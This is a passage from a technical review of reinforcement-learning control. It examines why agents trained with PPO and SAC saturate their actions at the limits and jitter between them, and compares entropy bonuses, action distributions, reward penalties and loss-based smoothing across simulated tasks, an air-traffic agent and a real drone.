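The slope of the action's entropy with respect to log σ also changes, to 1 − 2σ²E[1 − tanh²u]. When u has a mean of zero, this slope reaches zero at σ ≈ 0.87. Beyond that, more noise lowers the entropy because the actions pile up at the two limits. The entropy of u has no upper limit, but Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) note in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* that tanh puts one on the policy's entropy.

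This mathematics is not new, and He and colleagues point out that SAC already measures entropy after squashing. Their contribution was to test how much the choice between measuring it before and after squashing matters in PPO.

### One task, three entropy bonuses

For this test, they replaced clipping with tanh and trained MyoLeg agents with the entropy of u, with no entropy bonus, and with the entropy of a. Everything else about the algorithm stayed the same. These are averages over three training runs of 145 million steps each:

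| | Entropy of u | No bonus | Entropy of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-boundary occupancy | 71.4% | 29.8% | 18.8% |
| With the noise removed | 60.7% | 25.7% | 11.6% |
| With the mean centred | 51.8% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Typical σ | 2.42 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Return | 13,829 | 16,011 | 15,539 |

The agents that saturated most also had the lowest returns, so their extra saturation was probably not optimal. When they always took their mean action instead of sampling, their average return was only 899. Their means were mostly near the limits but did not form a good bang-bang controller.

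The agents trained without a bonus still saturated about 30% of the time and had the highest return, so some of that saturation may have been useful.

The entropy of u led to these extreme means even though its gradient with respect to them is zero. He et al. measured the gradients late in training and found that the rest of PPO's objective pushed the means outwards only weakly, if at all. One possible explanation is that more noise requires a larger mean to produce the same average action. For tanh(u) to average 0.5, the mean of u must be about 0.65 when σ is 0.5 and about 1.75 when σ is 2.42. Since tanh(1.75) is 0.94, the larger mean counts as saturated even though the average action is only half of full force.

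He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a separate implementation of PPO on Dog-Stand, the Control Suite task with 38 action components. Near-boundary occupancy was 45.6% with a bonus for the entropy of u, 23.6% with no bonus and 5.3% with a bonus for the entropy of a. The order was the same in every training run, for margins from 1% to 10%. Mean occupancy also followed this order when all the policies were evaluated on the same states.

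In the dogs trained with the entropy of u, an action component jumped directly from one limit to the other about 4.7 times a second, compared with 0.8 times with no bonus and 0.06 times with the entropy of a. With the sampling noise removed, the rate for the entropy of u was still 2.3 jumps a second, so the learned means were jumping too.

They also tried replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty on means far from the centre. A penalty on μ² cut near-boundary occupancy to 2.5%, and a penalty on tanh²μ cut it to 0.2%. The returns were 465 and 484, compared with 464 for the agents with neither a bonus nor a penalty, so saturation wasn't improving those agents' returns.

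The bonus for the entropy of a gave a return of 594, the highest in the Dog-Stand experiments. The agents' means were distributed almost exactly as they were under the μ² penalty, but the agents kept more noise. Pulling the means inwards therefore doesn't explain the bonus's whole effect, though the experiment doesn't show that the extra noise caused the higher return.

All of these returns are well below the maximum of 1,000, and a much better policy might need more force. The experiments also used only PPO, with one learned, state-independent σ per action component. Within these limits, there is strong evidence that a standard training choice can cause saturation, because the effect appeared in two tasks and two implementations.

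### Outputs that drift into the flat part of tanh

SAC's actor follows the slope of the critic's Q, but it controls u rather than a, so by the chain rule

∂Q/∂u = (1 − a²) ∂Q/∂a.

The factor 1 − a² is 0.19 at a = 0.9 and 0.02 at a = 0.99. In *Beyond Distributions*, Lin (2025) sampled values of u from a trained SAC policy and found that the factor was below 0.05 for 46.4% of them.

The factor is never exactly zero. If Q keeps rising as the action approaches a limit, as the sign rule predicts for free actions, no finite value of u is best, and every update moves u a little further out. The small factor also slows u's return if the critic changes its estimate. With plain gradient steps and a constant slope of Q, moving u from 3 to 0 takes about 37 times as long as moving it from 1 to 0. Optimizers that rescale small gradients can shorten this delay.

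In *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed this drift by training SAC on two simulated walking bodies with and without its entropy term. On Humanoid, which has 17 action components, the means μ stayed mostly between −1.5 and 1.5 with the entropy term. Without it, most were far outside the range from −10 to 10, the actions stayed at their limits, and the return was much lower. At μ = 10, noise with σ = 0.3 changes the action by only about a hundred-millionth, so the agent had almost stopped exploring.

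On Walker, which has six action components, the means stayed mostly between −1 and 1 even without the entropy term, and the agent did nearly as well as with it. The drift therefore doesn't always happen. The plots of means and actions cover only one representative component for each body, so they don't show how many components drifted.

Wang and colleagues then dropped the entropy term and instead rescaled the actor's outputs whenever their average magnitude exceeded 1. This version matched SAC on five tasks, including Humanoid. They concluded that the main benefit of entropy on these benchmarks is to keep the actor's outputs out of the flat part of tanh. Limiting the outputs improved the return on Humanoid, whereas it should have reduced the return if saturation had been optimal there.

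### How far a soft optimizer goes

SAC's entropy term prevents drift and also changes which policy is optimal. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018) defines the objective as the expected sum of rewards plus α times the policy's entropy at each step, where α is called the temperature. Given an estimate of Q, the best distribution over actions is proportional to exp(Q/α). Actions with higher Q are more likely, but the agent doesn't put all its probability on the best one.

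Suppose Q is linear in a single action, as it nearly is over a short step when actions are free, and let its slope be k times the temperature. The best density is then proportional to e^(ka) between −1 and 1. The integral of e^(ka) over that range is

Z(k) = 2 sinh(k)/k,

and the average action is the derivative of log Z with respect to k:

E[a] = coth(k) − 1/k.

Near-boundary occupancy, at |a| ≥ 0.9, is 1 − sinh(0.9k)/sinh(k).

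| k | Average action | Near-boundary occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 63% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 99% |

An ordinary optimizer chooses a = 1 for every positive k. The soft optimizer's most likely action is also a = 1, but it samples from the whole range of actions, and its average action approaches 1 only when k is large.

Unlike the sign rule, this policy depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the reward by ten without changing the temperature multiplies k by ten, which can turn a moderate policy into a mostly saturated one. The policy also depends on the length of the time step, because the slope of Q is φΔt. With 100 steps a second, the slope at the start of the cart's one-metre trip is 0.01, so the temperature must be as low as 0.001 for the average push to reach 90% of full force.

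SAC's policy is a Gaussian passed through tanh, which can only approximate the exponential density, and many implementations also adjust the temperature during training. Still, the calculation shows that a training objective that rewards randomness can by itself keep an agent well inside its action limits, even on a task whose optimal control is bang-bang.

### Restoring the lost gradient

If the optimum is at a limit, where tanh weakens the gradient, restoring the gradient might help. Shamass (2026) tried this on the minimum-time cart in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*. The study is small and has a single author, but it covers ten training seeds on a problem with a known optimum.

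The cart started up to one metre from the mark and moved in steps of 0.05 seconds. Each step subtracted 1 point, and an episode ended when both the distance and the speed were below 0.1, or after 200 steps. The training reward also included a shaping term that does not change the optimal policy. A hand-built bang-bang controller averaged −30.3 points.

Plain SAC averaged a score of −31.6, within 5% of the optimum, even though only 32% of its actions were saturated (|a| ≥ 0.9) and its average |a| was 0.69. The earlier calculations for the cart showed that intermediate actions near the switch add very little time, so an agent can score nearly optimally with low saturation.

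Shamass then added a term to the actor's training that passes on the slope of Q without the factor 1 − a². At a = 0.99, this makes the critic's push about 50 times stronger. These are the results:

| Training method | Score | Trips that reached the mark | Saturated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | −31.6 | 100% | 32% |
| Extra gradient everywhere | −195.5 | 2% | 99% |
| Extra gradient only near the limits | −108.6 | 58% | 5% |

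With the extra gradient applied everywhere, the agent saturated almost all the time, as the optimal controller does, but got nearly the worst possible score because it pushed at full force without switching at the right moment. In a histogram of |a|, it would look much closer to optimal than plain SAC does. Saturation therefore doesn't prove that a policy is optimal, even on a task where the optimal policy is saturated throughout.

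In plain SAC, the critic pushes u outwards in proportion to k(1 − a²), and the entropy term pulls it back in proportion to 2a. With little noise and a linear Q, these balance at a = 0.62 when k = 2 and at about 0.90 when k = 10. The extra gradient changes the outward push to k(2 − a²). For k of 2 or more, this exceeds 2a at every point inside the limits, so u grows without bound. The extra gradient therefore changes what the agent is trained to do, rather than getting it to the same policy faster. A u that has moved far out is also slow to return when the cart needs to brake.

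With the extra gradient limited to actions with |a| between 0.9 and 0.999, the agent was less saturated than plain SAC but still did much worse.

Shamass also tried the limited version in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where full braking might be useful. The limited version didn't clearly improve driving. Compared with SAC's usual entropy tuning, it had fewer collisions but left the road more often. Most of the driving comparisons used a single seed, so they add little to the cart result.

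### Two methods in the same maze

Saturation can differ just as much between algorithms without any deliberate change to the entropy or the gradient. In the humanoid maze from *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, two methods based on SAC had saturation rates of 92.3% and 0.7%. The first gave the agent the coordinates of its goal, and the second gave it a direction towards the goal in a learned representation of the maze.

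Neither agent had learned to solve the maze. In the same evaluations, the less saturated agent reached the goal 6.2% of the time and the more saturated one never did. The 92.3% figure therefore comes from a failed policy and is not evidence about the best way to control a humanoid.

The difference also varied across tasks. In a simple maze for a four-legged robot, the saturation rate was 12.9% for the agent that received a direction and 16.9% for the one that received coordinates. In the hardest maze for that robot, the agent that received a direction had the higher rate, 60.7% compared with 35.5%. Knowing both the task and the general family of algorithm therefore isn't enough to predict how much an agent will saturate.

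### Distributions that fit inside the limits

Replacing clipping with tanh is a small change to how a policy handles its action limits. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared the two in a study of more than 250,000 agents. Tanh did slightly better overall and 30% better on HalfCheetah, but they suspect this was mostly because it makes actions smaller at the start of training. The MyoLeg results show that tanh alone doesn't prevent saturation.

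One can also choose a distribution that never leaves the allowed range. The Beta distribution is defined on the interval from 0 to 1, with a density proportional to

x^(m−1)(1 − x)^(n−1),

where the network outputs the positive numbers m and n. If both are greater than 1, the density falls to zero at the limits. If both are less than 1, it piles up there. With m = 20 and n = 1, about 64% of samples are within 5% of the upper limit, so a Beta policy can still saturate if that earns more reward.

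He and colleagues' less saturated muscle agent used a Beta distribution. It averaged a return of 13,698 with 15.3% of its commands near a limit, compared with 12,389 and 89.1% for the clipped Gaussian. The improvement could come from the distribution, the entropy bonus, or both, because the bonus for a Beta policy applies directly to the executed action a. A tanh-squashed Gaussian with its entropy bonus also applied to a had 18.8% of its commands near a limit, which suggests that the entropy bonus accounts for much of the reduction in saturation.

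Lin objects that Beta policies scale poorly to many action components and make it harder to pass gradients through sampled actions. The muscle agent had 80 action components, which counts against the first objection. The second applies to SAC, which differentiates through its samples, but not to PPO, which uses only the probability of each sampled action.

Lin's alternative, Geometric Action Control, does away with an explicit probability distribution. The network outputs a direction μ, which is a vector of length 1 with one entry per action component, and a weight w between 0 and 1. The agent draws a random direction ξ and takes the action

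a = r × normalize(wμ + (1 − w)ξ),

where "normalize" rescales a vector to length 1 and r sets the overall size of the action, usually 2.5. When w is close to 1, the agent follows its chosen direction almost exactly. When w is close to 0, it acts almost at random. There is no tanh to flatten the gradient.

This method had the highest average return over five seeds on four of six MuJoCo tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored 5,633, compared with 4,094 for SAC. It did worse than SAC on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and on Pusher, a robot arm. Lin attributes this to the fixed length of the action vector, which suits coordinated walking better than tasks with asymmetric movements or contact.

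These results don't show that agents do better away from their limits. Avoiding tanh removes one cause of saturation, but on HalfCheetah the method still builds some saturation into every action. The task has six action components, and the longest vector within its limits has length √6, or about 2.45. An action of length 2.5 therefore always has at least one component beyond a limit, and a simulator that enforces the limits will saturate it. When Lin reduced r to 1.5 on this task, the return fell by 43%.

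## Rapid action changes and the reward penalties against them

The causes of saturation in the previous section don't fully explain jitter, because a saturated agent could simply hold one limit.

Some jitter is sampling noise. If an agent draws each action from a Gaussian with a fixed mean and a standard deviation of 0.3, consecutive actions typically differ by about 0.42, even if the state never changes. Always executing the mean removes this noise, but not the jitter that comes from how the policy responds to the state. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) reports that deterministic policies also oscillate, and He and colleagues' dogs still jumped between limits without the sampling noise.

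### Coarse actions and small differences in value

Suppose the cart's controller can only choose +1 or −1, and chooses every 0.05 seconds. Each choice changes the cart's velocity by 0.05 metres per second, so the cart can never stay at rest. It stays steadiest when the controller alternates between the two actions, so that the velocity swings between −0.025 and +0.025 metres per second and the cart moves back and forth by about 0.6 millimetres. More training can't remove these reversals, but adding zero as a third action would.

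An agent with the full range of actions could choose zero, but it may still jitter because the critic's estimates are too rough. By the short-step expansion, the values of full forward and full reverse differ by about

2Δt|φ|.

At 100 steps a second, this gap is 0.02 when |φ| = 1 and 0.002 when |φ| = 0.1. Suppose the critic's error in estimating the gap is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The critic would rate the wrong limit higher about 2% of the time when |φ| = 1 and 42% of the time when |φ| = 0.1. If the errors were independent from step to step, an agent that always took the higher-rated limit would reverse on about 4% of steps in the first case and 49% in the second.

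A network's errors at neighbouring states are usually similar, so real agents should reverse less often than this. Still, we should expect the most jitter where φ is close to zero. A wrong action there reduces the return very little, so training does little to correct it.

Shorter time steps shrink the gap further. This may help explain why neural networks seem more prone to jitter when they can change the action much faster than the system responds, as Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues found in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Engineers usually like to sample a system several times faster than it responds, because this helps them separate noise from real motion.

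Mysore and colleagues also found jitter in a task with no noise and no momentum. The agent observes its distance s from a goal, and its action a moves it by that amount. The best action is a = s, which reaches the goal in one step. Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), a successor of DDPG, learned an almost two-valued policy that kept overshooting the goal, and the other algorithms they tried behaved similarly. The researchers suspect that oscillation learned early in training is a local optimum that the agents fail to leave. When the goal is close, the best action is well inside the limits, so the sign rule can't explain the result.

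### How sensitive the best action is to the state

Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, calculate how quickly the best action changes with the state. If the best action a* lies inside the limits, the slope of Q with respect to the action is zero there. After a small change in the state, a* must move so that the slope is zero again. For a single state variable and a single action, this gives

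da*/ds = −(∂²Q/∂s∂a) / (∂²Q/∂a²).

The numerator measures how much the slope changes with the state. The denominator is the curvature of Q with respect to the action. If Q is nearly flat around its peak, the denominator is close to zero, so a tiny change in the state can move the best action a long way.

With an action cost of ρa², the short-step expansion gives a numerator of Δt dφ/ds and a denominator of −2ρΔt. The time step cancels, leaving

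da*/ds = (dφ/ds)/(2ρ).

Under the earlier rule a* = φ/(2ρ), the best action becomes more sensitive to the state as ρ gets smaller, and at ρ = 0 it jumps from one limit to the other. An agent with no penalty on action size can therefore have a jumpy policy even if its critic is perfect. Errors in the critic add more jumps because they make the slope of Q vary more with the state.

The formula doesn't apply when the best action is at a limit, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. In He and colleagues' experiments on MyoLeg, 71% of the tanh agents' commands were near a limit, so Lee and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that actions bounded by tanh rarely reach the limits in practice. The formula also requires Q to curve downwards at the best action, and Lee and colleagues found that ordinary critics met their curvature condition in only 14–47% of the states the agents visited. The formula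 therefore explains some of the jitter, but it can't apply to most states in these experiments.

Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, instead attribute rapid action changes to an actor that overreacts to small changes in the state. The two explanations are compatible, because if the critic's best action is sensitive to the state, an actor that follows the critic will become sensitive too.

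### An agent that pays nothing for switching

Jitter is also common because many rewards don't penalize it. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO agent to guide two simulated aircraft along their routes. Every six seconds, the agent could turn one aircraft ten degrees left or right, or do nothing. The reward depended on each aircraft's distance from the middle of its route, with bonuses for staying in the airspace and leaving it at the right point.

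Over 100 episodes of half an hour each, the agent issued a mean of 113 commands per episode, or about one every 16 seconds. It often alternated between left and right. The reward did not penalize commands, so issuing another one paid off even if it improved the position only slightly. In real air traffic control, each command adds to the workload of a pilot and a controller and takes up time on a shared radio frequency.

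Coarse actions may have contributed, because an aircraft whose route runs between two available headings has to alternate between them to stay near the middle. But another agent with the same ten-degree turns issued only 14.5 commands per episode after Carvell and colleagues added a penalty for acting again too soon. Its state included the time since the last command.

The new term, called action damping, depends on the number of steps n since the last command. Until n reaches 10, it adds n/10 − 1 to the reward, multiplied by a weight of 0.25. The damped agent also received a bonus for issuing fewer than 30 commands per aircraft, which the first agent did not, so the 87% reduction can't be attributed to the damping term alone.

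### Measuring smoothness

To compare remedies, researchers need a number for how much an action signal jitters. Mysore and colleagues use a Fourier transform to split the signal into sine waves of different frequencies. They then compute the *smoothness score*

Sm = (2/(n f_s)) Σ Mᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ and Mᵢ are the frequency and amplitude of the i-th wave, n is the number of waves, and f_s is the number of actions per second. Despite the name, a lower score means a smoother signal. Kwak and Hwang use the same formula in their 2026 paper.

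A constant action has only a zero-frequency component, so it scores zero whether the motor is off or at full force. The score is also proportional to the size of the action. An agent that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 gets a tenth of the score of one that alternates between +1 and −1, although both reverse equally often. To see whether a policy has become steadier or just weaker, one also needs to know how large its actions are. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) reports the squared size of the action separately for this or a similar reason.

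The score can also rank signals in a surprising order, because a single sudden jump adds to it at every frequency. A jump contains waves of many frequencies, whose amplitudes are roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is the frequency. The score multiplies each amplitude by f, which almost cancels this decline.

In a 1,000-step episode, a controller that switches once, from +1 to −1 at the halfway point, scores about 0.0015. A controller that reverses every two steps, 499 times in all, scores about 0.0014, so it is slightly smoother by this measure. The transform treats the episode as repeating, which adds a second switch when the first controller returns to +1, but two is still far fewer than 499. Counting the reversals directly would separate the two controllers.

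Mysore and colleagues warn against comparing smoothness scores between different problems, and comparing them between papers also looks unreliable. For SAC on Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, they report a score of 0.006, while Kwak and Hwang report 0.051. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the scores are 0.008 and 0.296. The agents differ, but gaps this large suggest that the two papers also process the signal differently. The score also depends on the length of the recording, because a signal with a single switch gets half the score if the recording is twice as long.

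### What each penalty measures

The simplest way to discourage jitter is to subtract a penalty from the reward. One can penalize the size of the action, its change since the last step (the first difference), or the change in that change (the second difference). Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go one step further and penalize the squared third difference,

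(aₜ − 3aₜ₋₁ + 3aₜ₋₂ − aₜ₋₃)².

They call it jerk, by analogy with the third derivative of position. These are the results for five signals of eight steps each, with the squared differences added up over each signal:

| Action signal | Mean square | First differences | Second differences | Third differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for four steps, then −1 for four | 1 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Steady ramp from +1 to −1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
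| Alternating +1 and −1 | 1 | 28 | 96 | 320 |
| Alternating +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 3.2 |
| Constant +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An action cost based on the mean square can reduce jitter by making the actions smaller, but it doesn't favor a steady push over an alternating one of the same size. At full force, a constant push, a single switch of direction and constant reversals all get the same penalty.

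A rate penalty discourages rapid action changes, but an agent can avoid it entirely by holding a saturated action constant. If the penalty is on the squared change, one useful switch also incurs a much larger penalty than a small oscillation, because a full reversal from +1 to −1 is penalized as much as 100 steps of alternating between +0.1 and −0.1.

Penalties on second or third differences are zero for a steady ramp, however steep. Relative to a single switch, they also penalize constant alternation more heavily than a first-difference penalty does. The penalty for alternating at full force is 7 times that for one switch with first differences, 12 times with second differences, and about 13 times with third differences.

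### One jump or many small steps

The shape of a rate penalty matters as well. Suppose an action has to move from +1 to −1, either in one jump of size 2 or in seven equal steps of size 2/7:

| Penalty per step | One jump | Seven equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| (Δa)² | 4 | 0.57 |
| \|Δa\| | 2 | 2 |
| log(1 + \|Δa\|) | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| 1 − exp(−2\|Δa\|) | 0.98 | 3.05 |

The squared penalty grows faster than the size of the change, so splitting a move into smaller steps lowers the total penalty. The absolute penalty depends only on the total distance the action travels, so it is the same for a ramp and a jump, but going back and forth increases it. The logarithmic and exponential penalties flatten out for large changes, so a single jump incurs a smaller penalty than a gradual move.

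*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses the exponential shape to train a legged robot with an arm. The method adds a reward for each joint instead of subtracting a penalty. This reward is largest when the action doesn't change and falls exponentially with the size of the change. It stays between zero and a fixed maximum, so no single jump can outweigh everything else. The stated aim is soft and stable motion, but on its own this term does little to discourage making a large jump larger. With the scale used in the table, doubling a jump from 1 to 2 lowers the reward by only 0.12.

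*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the logarithmic and absolute penalties. The agent controls seven fans in a simulated office, each with four settings from off to high, and chooses new settings every five minutes. Fluctuation is measured as the sum of the squared changes in the fans' settings. Over three training runs, the mean fluctuation was 6.86 without a penalty, 4.01 with the logarithmic penalty and 2.13 with the absolute one.

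The two penalties had different weights, 5 for the logarithmic and 3 for the absolute, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of their shapes. The penalty for changing a fan by one setting was 3.5 with the logarithmic form and 3 with the absolute form. For changing it from off to high, the penalties were 6.9 and 9. The logarithmic penalty was therefore higher for small changes and lower for large ones. Large changes dominate the measure of fluctuation, because a change of three settings counts nine times as much as a change of one. This probably explains at least part of the result.

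With its damping term, the air traffic agent learns to issue commands in bursts. If the count restarts at zero after each command, seven widely spaced commands incur a total penalty of 38.5 before weighting, or 5.5 each, while seven in a row incur only 11.5. Carvell and colleagues merged each burst into a single command. When the agent selects a ten-degree right turn, they update the commanded heading and query the policy again before the simulation advances, repeating this until the agent stops selecting the same turn. Seven small turns become "turn right 70 degrees", and the mean number of commands falls from 14.5 to 7.2.

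The control rate matters for all of these penalties. Under the squared penalty, a ramp from +1 to −1 over half a second incurs a total penalty of 0.08 at 100 steps a second and 0.04 at 200. A sudden jump incurs 4 at either rate. An agent that alternates at every step incurs twice the penalty per second at the higher rate. A penalty weight that works well at one control rate may therefore need retuning at another.

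### Why the state must include the previous action

Leaving the previous action out of the state makes a rate penalty unpredictable, and it can also hide which action is best. Suppose a controller's action is either −1 or +1 and the penalty is 0.01 times the squared change in action, so a full reversal incurs a penalty of 0.04. Suppose also that in some state near the mark, pushing forwards is worth 0.02 more than pushing backwards before the penalty. A controller that is already pushing forwards should continue, but so should one that is pushing backwards, because the penalty for reversing is larger than the gain. The best action therefore differs between two carts with the same position and velocity, so no policy that depends only on position and velocity can be right for both.

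The penalty suppresses jitter because a small error in the critic no longer flips the action unless the apparent gain exceeds the penalty for a reversal. In the earlier example, the critic's errors were typically about 0.01. If the penalty for a reversal is 0.03, most of these errors would no longer cause a switch, and the penalty for the one switch that the cart needs would be only 1.5% of the penalty for the two-second trip itself. However, when useful switches are worth no more than the critic's errors, no penalty weight can suppress the bad switches and keep the good ones.

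Penalizing higher-order differences between actions requires including more past actions in the state. Ahmed and colleagues add the last three, the number their third-difference penalty requires. Mysore and colleagues also needed past actions in the state when they filtered the agent's actions during training, because a filter's output depends on earlier actions. Their preliminary tests suggested that the agent could fail to learn at all without that history.

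### Penalties on walking and running tasks

Seyde and colleagues tested their action cost and rate penalty on Walker and Quadruped tasks. On Quadruped Run, the plotted means of the trained policies became smaller and changed more smoothly, as intended.

Seyde and colleagues tested the penalized agents with the same slow control rates and faulty sensors as before, and found them only slightly more robust. On Quadruped, the penalties could also lower the score on the original reward. Some of the large or rapid actions may have helped the robot to run, or the modified reward may have been harder to learn from. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

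Ahmed and colleagues compared penalties on first, second and third differences in PPO agents, with five training runs of a million steps for each. They measured jitter as the standard deviation of the third difference, so lower is smoother:

| Penalty | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: jitter | Hopper: reward | Hopper: jitter | LunarLander: reward | LunarLander: jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
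| None | 1,052 | 6.81 | 1,977 | 8.01 | 204 | 2.52 |
| First difference | 990 | 2.81 | 1,711 | 2.57 | 102 | 2.22 |
| Second difference | 937 | 1.73 | 1,577 | 2.83 | 185 | 1.50 |
| Third difference | 725 | 1.44 | 1,379 | 1.82 | 230 | 1.05 |

The third-difference penalty gave the lowest jitter on all four tasks. It hardly affected the reward on Reacher, but it cut the reward on HalfCheetah by 31%, more than the "modest performance cost" that the paper describes. The rewards on Hopper and LunarLander varied so much between runs that the differences are hard to interpret.

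These results are weaker evidence for penalizing third differences than they appear. The measure of jitter is based on the same quantity that the third-difference penalty reduces, which favors that penalty. Ahmed and colleagues gave all three penalties a weight of 0.1 to make the comparison direct, but equal weights don't make the penalties equally strong. For independent random noise with variance σ², the expected squared difference is 2σ² for first differences, 6σ² for second and 20σ² for third. A first-difference penalty with ten times the weight might have done just as well. Testing this would require tuning each weight and comparing the penalties at the same reward, using a measure that none of them directly targets.

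They did use such a measure in a second experiment, on a simulated two-zone heating and ventilation system, where smooth control reduced the number of times the equipment switched by 60%. This result is more useful because switching wears out equipment and none of the penalties counts switches directly. The simulator's dynamics came from data on a real building, but the agent controlled only the simulation. The paper's figures for the extra energy used by frequent switching come from earlier research, not this experiment.

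Yang and colleagues' office is a more direct test of whether smoother control saves energy. They argue that it does, because it avoids overshooting the desired temperature. A penalty on switching reliably reduced switching in this office, but it did not reliably save energy. Their own agent used about 138 kilowatt-hours with or without a penalty, and the occupants were about equally comfortable either way. The other nine controllers in their comparison all used more energy with the absolute penalty than without it (PPO, for example, went from 154.8 to 159.7 kilowatt-hours), and under eight of them the occupants were also less comfortable.

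### When a penalty stops the agent from exploring

A penalty affects how an agent learns as well as which policy is best. Seyde and colleagues first showed this with a point that moves around a plane and receives no reward. An agent restricted to actions at the limits covered the largest area. Adding a quadratic penalty on actions increased its lead, because the agents that could take smaller actions moved less to avoid the penalty.

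In a second version, the plane had a few rewarding regions of different value. Large actions helped the two-valued agent escape the less valuable regions but made it harder to stay in the best one.

They then compared Gaussian, two-valued and bang-off-bang agents on Cartpole Swingup, Walker Walk and Quadruped Run with sparse rewards. On the Walker and Quadruped tasks, they replaced every step reward below 0.5 with zero and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1, so an agent got no reward until it was already doing fairly well. In the penalized versions, they also subtracted 0.5 times the average of a² over the action components from the reward.

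With dense rewards, the Gaussian, bang-off-bang and two-valued agents did about equally well. They also reached similar final scores on the sparse-reward Cartpole and Walker tasks without a penalty, though the two-valued agents learned faster. With the penalty, the Gaussian and bang-off-bang agents stopped exploring and ended with a return of zero, while the two-valued agents still solved the tasks.

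A two-valued agent incurs a penalty of 0.5 per step whatever it does, but a Gaussian agent can reduce its penalty by taking smaller actions. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and actions clipped to the limits, its penalty would average about 0.26 per step, or 260 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Until it finds a reward, taking smaller actions always improves its return but makes it less likely to find one. An agent that received the full reward of 1 per step would still have a positive return even if it used full force throughout.

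An agent that stands still instead of attempting the task also gets a perfect smoothness score, so smoothness is informative only alongside the return on the original task.

The sparse tests used only the quadratic cost. A rate penalty might interfere less, because it would let an agent explore with long, steady pushes. But the usual exploration noise changes at every step, so a rate penalty would discourage it too. Yang and colleagues tried a logarithmic penalty for a related reason, to stop the smoothness term from dominating the reward during early random exploration.

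### From a simulated reward to a real drone

A penalty that works in simulation may not work on a real machine. Neuroflight, a learned controller for a quadrotor drone, used a carefully engineered reward to encourage smooth control. Mysore and colleagues flew its best agent against a PID controller, a classical feedback rule based on the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change:

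| Controller on the real drone | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.0004 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 0.0043 |

Neuroflight and the PID controller followed the pilot's commands about equally well, but Neuroflight drew almost three times as much current. Its rapid changes in motor commands could overheat the motors, and most agents trained the same way weren't fit to fly. Even in simulation, its smoothness score, where higher means less smooth, was about 11 times the PID controller's, so the reward hadn't removed the jitter there either. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the agents had adapted too closely to the simulator and its complicated reward.

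A similar trade-off occurs in humanoid robots. *Athena-WBC* (2026) compares controllers that make a simulated humanoid follow recorded human movements, and concludes that smoothness penalties in the reward make tracking too conservative. But a controller trained without any smoothing had more high-frequency energy in its actions than the baseline controller on 4,309 of 4,319 recordings.

Mysore and colleagues argue that a reward is an indirect way to encourage smoothness. The agent receives only a total reward at each step, so a critic has to learn from many totals how the smoothness term depends on the action. Its estimate of this term can be wrong, as it can for the rest of the reward. But one can calculate the change in a policy's output between two states directly from the network, without a critic.

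## Making the policy itself smoother

A designer can put that calculation into the actor's training loss and leave the reward alone. The loss becomes

L = L_task + λ × (difference between the policy's outputs in two states),

where L_task is the loss that the algorithm already minimizes, such as minus the critic's estimate of Q, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. The critic still estimates the return on the original task. The state doesn't need to include the previous action, because the loss compares two outputs of the current network and doesn't depend on what the agent did before.

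The short-step expansion gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose actions are free, so the part of Q that depends on the action is Δtφa, and suppose the policy outputs a′ in a neighbouring state. With a′ held fixed, the action that maximizes Δtφa − λ(a − a′)² is

a = a′ + Δtφ/(2λ),

clipped to the limits. At 100 steps a second and with λ = 0.01, the action differs from its neighbour by 0.5 when φ = 1, but by only 0.005 when φ = 0.01. The term therefore holds the action almost still where φ is close to zero, which is where jitter should be worst. If φ keeps the same sign over many steps, the differences add up and the action can still reach its limit.

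An agent with a rate penalty in its reward can learn a route that needs fewer reversals, because the penalty is part of the return. A term in the actor's loss normally can't teach an agent this, because the loss treats the recorded states as fixed and changes only what the policy outputs in them.

### Motion and sensor noise

A policy's input can change because the system moves or because the sensor errors change. Let the policy observe o = s + ε, where ε is the sensor error, and let μ(o) be its action without sampling noise. Let J be the matrix of slopes of μ with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule,

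da/dt = J ds/dt + J dε/dt.

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and J stretches a vector by at most some factor ‖J‖, so

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖ ‖dε/dt‖.

*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to separate two properties of a policy. *Temporal smoothness* means that the action changes little along the path the system takes, which keeps the first term small. *Spatial smoothness* means that the action changes little when the input moves slightly in any direction, which keeps the second term small. The second term contains the steepest slope because nobody knows in advance which way the sensor errors will point.

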